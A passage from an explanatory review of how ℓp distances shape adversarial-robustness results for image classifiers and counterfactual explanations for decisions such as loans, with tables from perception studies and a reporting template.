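The two ResNet-18 networks come from the same earlier work, which makes them the fairest comparison. Training with ℓ2 instead of ℓ∞ lowered the score under ℓ∞ by 13 points and raised the score under ℓ1 by 39. The ℓ2 network also scored higher than the three-norm network of Maini and colleagues in every column, so the norms named in a training method are a poor guide to the results.

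Robustness from ℓ∞ training transferred well to ℓ2 attacks but hardly at all to ℓ1 attacks. A likely reason is that the ℓ∞ ball includes evenly spread changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, but excludes drastic changes to a few pixels.

Public rankings leave out most of this. RobustBench, the main leaderboard, covers only ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and mostly ℓ∞. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on it for ℓ∞ and 20 for ℓ2. Rankings also depend on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

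All these percentages come from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, so they are upper limits on true robustness.

### Do people see the same thing?

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether two images separated by a small distance look alike to people. They asked 399 people to choose which of ten labels best described each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to mislead only a classifier, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to mislead people as well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

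| Limit | Images | Unaltered | Altered to mislead a classifier | Altered to mislead both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 4 to 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| ℓ2, distance 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| ℓ∞, distance 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The ℓ0 result is the most striking. One of the researchers edited the digits by hand, changing about 35 of 784 pixels on average, and people then nearly always read a different digit with high confidence. Most of the edits had changed which digit the image showed, so a classifier that kept the original label would have been wrong on those images.

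The other two results are less relevant to current practice. An ℓ2 distance of 6 is 12 times today's usual limit for CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to mislead people at lower limits. Asking people to label images is also a coarse test, since someone can recognise a dog in both images and still notice that one is speckled.

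For *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues showed 18 observers an original photograph beside an altered version and asked them to rate how visible the damage was, from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). They made 360 altered images by applying six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs. They compared the average ratings with three ℓp distances and 15 image-quality measures using rank correlation, where 1 would mean that a measure ranked the images exactly as the observers did.

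| Measure | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD, a model of visible distortion (not the median absolute deviation) | 0.973 |
| ℓ2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM, which compares local structure | 0.939 |
| ℓ0 | 0.915 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.645 |

The paper concludes that ℓp norms "do not correlate with human judgment", but its figures support this only for ℓ∞. Ordering the images by ℓ2 matched human judgment better than ordering them by SSIM, a widely used measure of similarity. However, the changes to the images ranged from invisible to severe, and a high correlation is easier to achieve over that range than among faint changes alone.

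The most common limit in robustness research, ℓ∞, is therefore the worst of these measures at ranking damage. Its score of 0.645 is a good reason not to use it to decide which of two attacks is less visible. Poor ranking matters less when ℓ∞ is used as a limit, because a limit only has to be low enough that every change within it leaves the subject of the picture the same.

### Shifts, rotations and changes of class

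Two images can also look alike when the distance between them is large. Suppose an image consists of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest possible change under all four distances. A viewer would still see the same stripes.

Real photographs give similar results. Sharif and colleagues measured two 32 × 32 photographs that a slight shift and rotation had turned into adversarial examples. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed, with an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.83 and an ℓ∞ distance of at least 0.87. Both images are far outside all the usual limits.

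Training within a norm ball gives little protection against shifts and rotations. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests, shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees reduced the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network to 8.9 per cent. A network trained on shifts and rotations kept 82.5 per cent accuracy under them but had no robustness to ℓ∞ changes. A network trained on both kinds of change kept 65.7 per cent against attacks using either one, but attacks that mixed them lowered this to 56.0 per cent. The rule that mixing gives an attacker no advantage holds only for ℓp changes on a nearly linear classifier.

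Conversely, a norm ball can be so large that it contains a different subject. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest MNIST digits of different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair under ℓ1 was a 7 and a 9, with a distance of 19.9 under ℓ1 and 3.21 under ℓ2. Adding or subtracting 0.3 at every pixel of the 7 would give an ℓ1 distance of 235 and an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, although the digit would probably still be legible. Under both norms, the 9 is therefore much closer to the 7 than the noisy copy is. Under ℓ∞ the order is reversed, with distances of 0.3 for the noisy copy and 0.996 for the 9. Goodfellow uses this example to argue for ℓ∞, but notes that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better on other examples.

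The same pair of digits shows a limit on how robust any classifier can be. The image halfway between them is 9.95 from each in ℓ1 distance and about 1.6 in ℓ2. Tramèr and Boneh used MNIST radii of 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2, so the halfway image lies inside both digits' balls. A classifier that was robust on both digits would have to label it both a 7 and a 9. This affects few images, since most digits are farther apart than the closest pair, but 100 per cent robust accuracy is not always the right target.

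ℓ∞ has a limit of this kind as well. Every image with values from 0 to 1 is within 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey. A classifier that was robust on every image at that radius would have to give all of them the same class.

### Distances learned from neural networks

Borji (2022) points out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that a single norm treats every pixel alike, although people pay more attention to edges and salient objects. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) instead replaces the norm with human judgements during the search for an adversarial example. This needs only a few rounds for each example, but training a classifier takes far too many examples for people to judge.

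The main automatic alternative is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It passes both images through an image-recognition neural network, records how strongly the units in each layer respond, normalises these responses, and takes the ℓ2 distance between those for the two images. LPIPS still uses a norm, but applies it to features such as edges and textures instead of raw pixels.

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested LPIPS on seven kinds of attack, including warping and recolouring. Participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same. Across about 14,000 answers, an attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the attack. ℓ2 did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used an untrained network. ℓ2 had done well in Fezza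 and colleagues' study, probably because none of the six attacks there moved or recoloured anything. However, the 0.94 correlation is based on averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS could still be wrong about many individual images.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers against changes within an LPIPS radius and tested them on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They counted an image as safe only if the classifier resisted ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping, recolouring and compression attacks on it. The best LPIPS-trained classifier, which had not seen any of these attacks before, resisted all five on 32.5 per cent of images, compared with 12.3 per cent for ℓ2 training and 0.5 per cent for ℓ∞ training.

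The wider protection came with lower accuracy on unaltered images and under ℓ∞ attack. On CIFAR-10, the version with the best overall result was right on 71.6 per cent of unaltered images and 28.7 per cent under ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, compared with 86.8 and 49.0 per cent for ordinary ℓ∞ training. When the attack could use any change within the LPIPS radius, accuracy fell to 9.8 per cent. The perceptual limit describes the problem better, but the classifiers trained within it were far from robust.

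LPIPS is a neural network, so an attacker can mislead it too. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) collected 12,227 cases in which all the judges had agreed on which of two distorted images was closer to an original. They added a faint change to the closer image, trying to make a distance measure rank the other one as closer. The third column covers only the cases in which the measure's ranking matched the judges' choice before the change.

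| Measure | Agreed with people at first | Reversed by a faint change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7% | 24% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 92.4% | 78% |
| DISTS, a later learned measure | 91.3% | 21% |

LPIPS matched human judgements best but was much easier to mislead than ℓ2. DISTS did well on both agreement and robustness in this test, but changing one well-chosen pixel reversed 67 per cent of its correct judgements, compared with 43 per cent for ℓ2.

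These attacks all made LPIPS overestimate a distance. An invisible change can therefore fall outside an LPIPS radius meant to include all such changes, and a classifier that is robust within the radius may still be vulnerable to that change. The experiment did not test the opposite error, in which a conspicuous change gets a small distance.

### A minimum requirement

Borji objects to limiting attacks to changes people cannot see. Someone who tampers with a road sign does not need the change to be invisible if nobody is checking, and systems that handle millions of images are built so that nobody has to check them. On this view, a classifier should resist every change that leaves the true class the same, however visible.

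The usual reply is that resisting changes within a norm limit is a minimum requirement. A classifier that resists all harmless changes must also resist the faint ones, so a failure within a small radius proves a defect. Laidlaw and colleagues' results support the first claim, since nearly all the images vulnerable to their ℓ2 attack were also vulnerable to their perceptual attack. A norm ball also has an exact definition, so two laboratories can run the same test, and a verifier can sometimes prove whether a classifier passes. The set of all changes that leave the true class the same has no comparable definition. The reply is convincing as long as the radius is too small to allow a change in the image's subject and nobody treats a pass as evidence of human-like vision.

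Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested that last inference in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four strong ImageNet classifiers trained within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The best had a robust accuracy of 62.3 per cent at that radius. The researchers generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one labelled a lion and the other a golden retriever, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels.

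On images made to split two classifiers, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while other people's majority choice matched them 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. This comparison makes the classifiers look worse than they are, because exactly one of the two agrees with any given answer on each image, so the average over all four classifiers has to be 50 per cent. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. These agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The result does not contradict the robustness scores, because these were new images outside any norm ball around a test photograph, not small changes to existing ones.

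### Stating a robustness claim

A robustness claim, like an explanation, should come with its norm, radius and scaling. Ghildyal and Liu used pixel values from −1 to 1, so their ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 equals 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 4/255. Many ImageNet programs subtract each colour channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, roughly 0.22 to 0.23. A limit of 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale then becomes about 0.07. Applying 4/255 after this step would test a ball less than a quarter as wide as intended.

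Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the claim also depends on the size of the image. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows every colour value in a 32 × 32 image to change by 2.3/255, but by only 0.33/255 in a 224 × 224 image, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers. This is partly why the usual ℓ2 limit for ImageNet is 3.

The claim should say whether the evidence is a proof or a set of failed attacks, and whether the percentage is of all images or only those the classifier got right before any attack. It should also name the untested changes. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with the best ℓ∞ result in Scionis and colleagues' tests, a full statement might be: "The classifier was tested on 1,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. Under every attack tried, it correctly classified 67.9 per cent of all the images within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, 70.1 per cent within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and 9.5 per cent within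 an ℓ1 radius of 12. These figures are upper limits, since stronger attacks may exist. The tests did not include shifts, rotations, recolouring or visible objects added to the scene."

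## Checking whether the distance produced the explanation

A program can find the nearest counterfactual correctly and still mislead people, because the features it lists may depend more on the distance than on the classifier. The six checks below catch different faults. The first ones need only the classifier, while the last ones need data, expert judgement or an estimate of how a person's circumstances may change.

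### Search again under the other norms

One check is to repeat the search under each of the other norms, with the same classifier, scaling and constraints, and compare which features change. On the three-feature classifier, the nearest counterfactual to (1, 1, 1) changes only feature 1 under ℓ1, but all three features under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which spread the change. Feature 1 is therefore the only one that changes under all three norms. Under ℓ0, changing any one of the three features gives an equally near counterfactual, so a program's choice among them is arbitrary and is not evidence against feature 1.

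For the refused applicant with counterfactuals A, B and C, no feature changes in all of the selected counterfactuals. ℓ0 selects a rise in income, while the other norms select combinations of changes that don't include income. A lender that reported only one of these counterfactuals would be presenting a result of its choice of norm as a fact about the decision.

Giving ℓ1 a small weight in the ℓ∞ search before comparing the results means that few features appear merely because moving them adds nothing to the distance.

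A feature can persist across norms without being necessary for changing the class. Holding the feature at its present value and searching again tests whether it is necessary. With feature 1 fixed, the class can still change, but only at three or four times the distance, depending on the norm.

Comparing norms cannot reveal a bad scaling, because they all use the same one. When the second feature was in units ten times larger, it had the largest change under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Repeating the search with at least one other reasonable scaling, such as the range instead of the MAD, is therefore worthwhile.

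### Restore each changed feature

One can test whether a changed feature was necessary by restoring its original value and running the classifier again. If the input keeps its new class, the change was unnecessary. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, describes a loan applicant for whom two alternative inputs both lead to approval and differ only in gender. An applicant who saw the more distant one would wrongly think that gender had affected the decision. Restoring the original gender produces the closer input, which is also approved, so the change in gender was unnecessary.

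When several changes are unnecessary, the order in which they are restored affects which changes remain. In the original loan example, suppose a program returns (45, 5, 2) for the applicant at (30, 8, 1). Restoring any one feature leaves the loan granted, but restoring all three brings back the refusal. Restoring income first makes the other two changes necessary, while restoring debts and years in the job first leaves only the change in income. With a few changed features, a program can test every combination. Three changes give six combinations besides the original and the full counterfactual.

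An unnecessary change also shows that a search minimizing the ℓ0, ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance did not reach the minimum. Restoring a changed feature to its original value always shortens these distances, so the nearest counterfactual under any of them cannot contain an unnecessary change.

An explanation can pass this check and still depend on the norm. For the three-feature classifier, the point (0.66, 1.34, 1.34) lies just past the ℓ∞ solution, with a score of −0.04 and class 0. Restoring feature 1 raises the score to 1.32, and restoring feature 2 or 3 raises it to 0.30. The class returns to 1 each time, so all three changes are necessary at these values. But the point (0.49, 1, 1), which changes only feature 1, also has a score of −0.04. Restoring a feature leaves the other changes at their current size, so it cannot show that a larger change to one feature would replace the other two. The search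 under ℓ1 does show this, so comparing norms is still necessary.

### Look for ties and near-ties

A program that returns one of several equally near answers has made a choice that neither the classifier nor the distance explains.

With an exact solver, the user can forbid the set of features that changed in the first answer and solve again, repeating this until the distance becomes clearly larger. With gradient search, the user can look for alternatives by starting from many random points. Wachter and colleagues did this because the search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. They kept the best result and suggested offering the others as a varied set of counterfactuals.

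Listing every answer within, say, 10 per cent of the minimum distance also catches near-ties. For the refused applicant, the list under ℓ1 contains C at 0.56 and A at 0.60. Under ℓ2 it contains C and B, and under ℓ∞ only B. Giving only the nearest answer under ℓ1 would have hidden that a rise in income (A) is almost as near as lower debts and higher savings (C). The 10 per cent margin is a matter of judgement, so the report should state it.

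### Explanation or adversarial noise?

An answer can pass all these checks and still be useless as an explanation, particularly if the input is an image. Researchers disagree about whether the distance causes this.

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why typical adversarial examples explain little, even though they are counterfactuals in form. Research on them did not use "appropriate distance functions", and most of it made small changes to many variables. The altered images also seemed to lie slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a good counterfactual should come from a possible world.

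Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. They cite an attack that can make a network misclassify most images as at least one other class by changing a single pixel. The change is sparse and visible, but still adversarial. On possible worlds, they point out that manipulated images are already part of the world people live in, and that adversarial images can fool classifiers even after being printed and photographed. They think the real difference is in what the features mean, since people can reason about income or a grade average but not about the brightness of one pixel.

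The one-pixel attack shows that a sparse norm does not guarantee an explanation. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) contrasts the many tiny changes of adversarial examples with the "sparse meaningful changes" of counterfactuals. That describes typical cases well, but the distinction depends mostly on whether the changes are meaningful, since adversarial changes can also be sparse.

Freiesleben argues that meaningful features are not enough either. In one example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. The number of pets is easy to understand, but the change is a trick. He also cites work that produced meaningful counterfactuals for images without first translating the pixels into concepts.

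His own criterion is whether the new class is correct. The classifier must get an adversarial example wrong, but it may get a counterfactual right or wrong. This definition of an adversarial example is narrower than the one robustness tools use, which requires only a change of class within the radius. He illustrates the difference with a perfect image classifier. For an image of a 3, the nearest image with a different class might be a similar-looking 9. That 9 is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples because it never makes a mistake. A smaller difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual has to be as near as possible, while an attacker needs only an input that is near enough.

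The argument from the perfect classifier is sound, but it shows only that no distance can define the difference, not that the distance is irrelevant in practice. Freiesleben explains why searches on images mostly find errors. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and those of different classes are far apart. The nearest input that the classifier assigns to another class therefore tends to lie where it has seen no examples and is unreliable. A poorly chosen distance can make this worse by favoring inputs that break the usual relationships between features. He leaves open whether a better distance would lead to fewer errors.

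Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the methods mathematically. They approximated the classifier by a linear score f with weights w and minimised (f(x′) − s)² plus λ times the distance, where s is the target score. Their solution simplifies to

δ = (s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖₂² + λ).

DeepFool's step towards a score of zero is −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂². When s = 0, the two converge as λ approaches zero. The paper also states that they coincide when λ = ‖w‖₂² / (‖w‖₂² − 1), but this does not follow from its formula. On the three-feature classifier, that value of λ gives the change (−0.420, 0.105, 0.105), which leaves a score of 0.11 and so does not reach the boundary.

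The formula also applies only to squared ℓ2 distance, not to the weighted ℓ1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended. The result therefore shows that counterfactual programs and attacks can do the same calculation when they use the same distance. The formulas don't include the correct class, so the result cannot show whether the answer is an error.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also proved that a counterfactual method and an attack method, both of which use generative models, have the same objective if they use the same model and can change any feature. Requiring realistic inputs therefore does not distinguish explanations from attacks either.

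In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues adopt Freiesleben's criterion and consider a bank where a panel of experts makes the final decision after seeing the classifier's score. Good advice to an applicant has to change the panel's decision as well as the classifier's. In experiments on common datasets, the choice of classifier often mattered more for this than the choice of cost function, which measures distance. More accurate and robust classifiers produced less adversarial advice. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) applies a similar idea by training the classifier to have plausible counterfactuals that respect limits set by the user.

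The practical check is to show the counterfactual to someone who can judge the case but does not know the classifier's answer. If that person would keep the original class, the counterfactual has probably exposed an error in the classifier. A developer may find this useful, but a loan applicant should not act on it. The check is harder when no correct answer exists apart from the classifier's decision. Browne and Swift point out that this is the case when a classifier alone decides who gets a loan. The lender then has to choose a standard, such as the judgement of experienced loan officers, and say which one it used.

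### Check how realistic the answer is

A counterfactual can change a few meaningful features and still describe a person who could not exist. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of telling a 21-year-old to have 15 years of credit history instead of three, which would require having had credit since the age of six.

To measure realism, they fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the training examples of the class that the counterfactual should join. The model describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The log-likelihood of a counterfactual is the logarithm of the model's density at that point, so a higher value means a more typical member of the class. Some values are positive because density can exceed 1. The table gives results for a logistic regression classifier on the Adult census data, with the largest numerical change measured in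 standard deviations.

| Method | Features changed | Largest numerical change | Median log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 14.00 | 1.07 | 345.03 |
| REVISE | 12.14 | 6.1 | 345.03 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 6.00 | 0.01 | 345.12 |
| SEV, nearest of several references | 1.34 | 2.86 | 156.88 |
| DiCE | 2.19 | 0.78 | −24,752.12 |
| SEV, one reference | 1.18 | 22.62 | −24,752.12 |

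The SEV methods replace as few features as possible with those of a reference point, which represents typical members of the other class. Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances from the instance until it finds one with a different class.

The methods in the table differ in how they search, what they minimise and how they handle categories, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the norm. The table seems to show that changing few features makes a counterfactual unrealistic, but results on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, point the other way. There the two SEV methods changed about 1.2 features and had the highest scores, 14.65 and 14.41, while Growing Spheres changed seven and scored 10.47. On a German credit dataset, using several reference points instead of one raised SEV's score from −124,914 to 50, although both versions changed fewer than two features on average.

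A single rare category could explain the whole gap in log-likelihood between DiCE and Growing Spheres. A Gaussian's log density falls by the squared change divided by twice the variance, so if a one-hot column has a variance of 0.00002 within a cloud, switching it from 0 to 1 lowers the log-likelihood by 25,000. DiCE and the one-reference SEV method also have exactly the same median and the same margin of error, 452.47, which is unlikely for two different methods and may be a copying error.

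A counterfactual can score highly without being a good explanation. Wachter and colleagues' method changed no numerical feature by more than about a hundredth of a standard deviation on average. After a change that small, a real person's data nearly always still describes a realistic person, even if the classifier's new answer is wrong.

Testing the effect of the norm requires changing only the norm and keeping the classifier, search method, scaling and constraints fixed. Raw log-likelihoods are hard to interpret and cannot be compared between datasets, so it is better to report the percentage of real members of the new class that have a lower log-likelihood than the counterfactual.

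### Check whether small setbacks undo it

The nearest counterfactual lies on or just past the decision boundary, so it has almost no margin for error. An applicant who needs an income of £45,000 and reaches £44,500 still gets a refusal.

Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, prove a general version of this. If a person falls short on any change that the nearest counterfactual recommends, they do not get the desired class. Falling short produces an input closer to the original, and if that input had the desired class, the counterfactual would not have been the nearest. Their distance combines ℓ1 and ℓ0, but the same argument works for ℓ2. It does not work for ℓ∞ when only one of several changes falls short, because the largest change may stay the same.

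They tested how much this matters on five datasets, with random forests and neural networks. They estimated how far each feature might drift, for example 10 per cent either way for savings. They searched for counterfactuals with and without allowing for this drift, and counted how often the two counterfactuals agreed to within 5 per cent of each feature's range. The table gives the results for random forests.

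| Dataset | Allowing for setbacks to changed features | Allowing for drift in unchanged features | Allowing for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 42% | 44% | 27% |
| Income (Adult) | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| House prices | 84% | 63% | 54% |
| Worker productivity | 57% | 37% | 26% |
| Reoffending | 37% | 8% | 6% |

An ordinary search therefore seldom found the same counterfactual as a search that allowed for both kinds of disturbance. House prices were the only exception.

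A person can always correct a setback in a feature they are changing by continuing in the same direction, but drift in a feature that should stay the same can be permanent. In the reoffending data, for example, a court delay could make a prisoner up to two years older, which no later action can reverse. A sparse counterfactual requires fewer changes that a person could fall short of, but it depends on more features staying the same.

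Virgolin and Fracaros report that disturbances generally raised the total cost to five to ten times the original estimate, and to more than 100 times on the income data. The largest figure is hard to reconcile with their definitions, which limit a setback to the size of the recommended change. At worst, a person would have to start again, which would only double the cost. The experiments probably used larger setbacks or a different definition of cost. The table above does not depend on these multiples.

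If features might change, the counterfactual should aim further. For example, if income might fall £2,000 short, the target should be £47,000. Allowing for setbacks can also change which counterfactual is best. In the paper's medical example, one treatment costs 3 but could need another 2.5 after a setback, while a second costs 4 but could need only another 1. The second is better because its total is 5 rather than 5.5, although the paper's caption states the reverse. When there is no setback, the cautious counterfactuals cost between one and seven times as much as the ordinary ones.

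The researchers tried 64 random disturbances of the unchanged features and counted how many kept the desired class. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee robustness, since the sample can miss a combination that changes the class. If a robustness tool supports the classifier, the user can centre a search on the counterfactual instead of the original instance and try to prove that no expected drift reverses the decision.

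The experiments did not compare norms, so they do not show which one gives the most stable answers.

### A reporting template

The table shows a completed report for the original loan example. The entries for the correct class and for realism are invented, and the rest follow from the lender's rule.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instance | Income 30, debts 8, one year in the job; refused |
| Distance | ℓ1, counting £1,000 or one year as one unit; no features held fixed |
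| Answer | Debts of 5 and two years in the job; distance 4 |
| Other norms | The same change is nearest under ℓ2 and tied for nearest under ℓ∞; ℓ0 selects an income of 45 |
| Restoration | Restoring either feature brings back the refusal |
| Other answers | Raising income alone also works, at distance 15 |
| Correct class | Two loan officers who had not seen the classifier's answer would grant the loan |
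| Realism | More typical than 40 per cent of past applicants who received a loan |
| Stability | Falling short on either change brings back the refusal; changes in income cannot |
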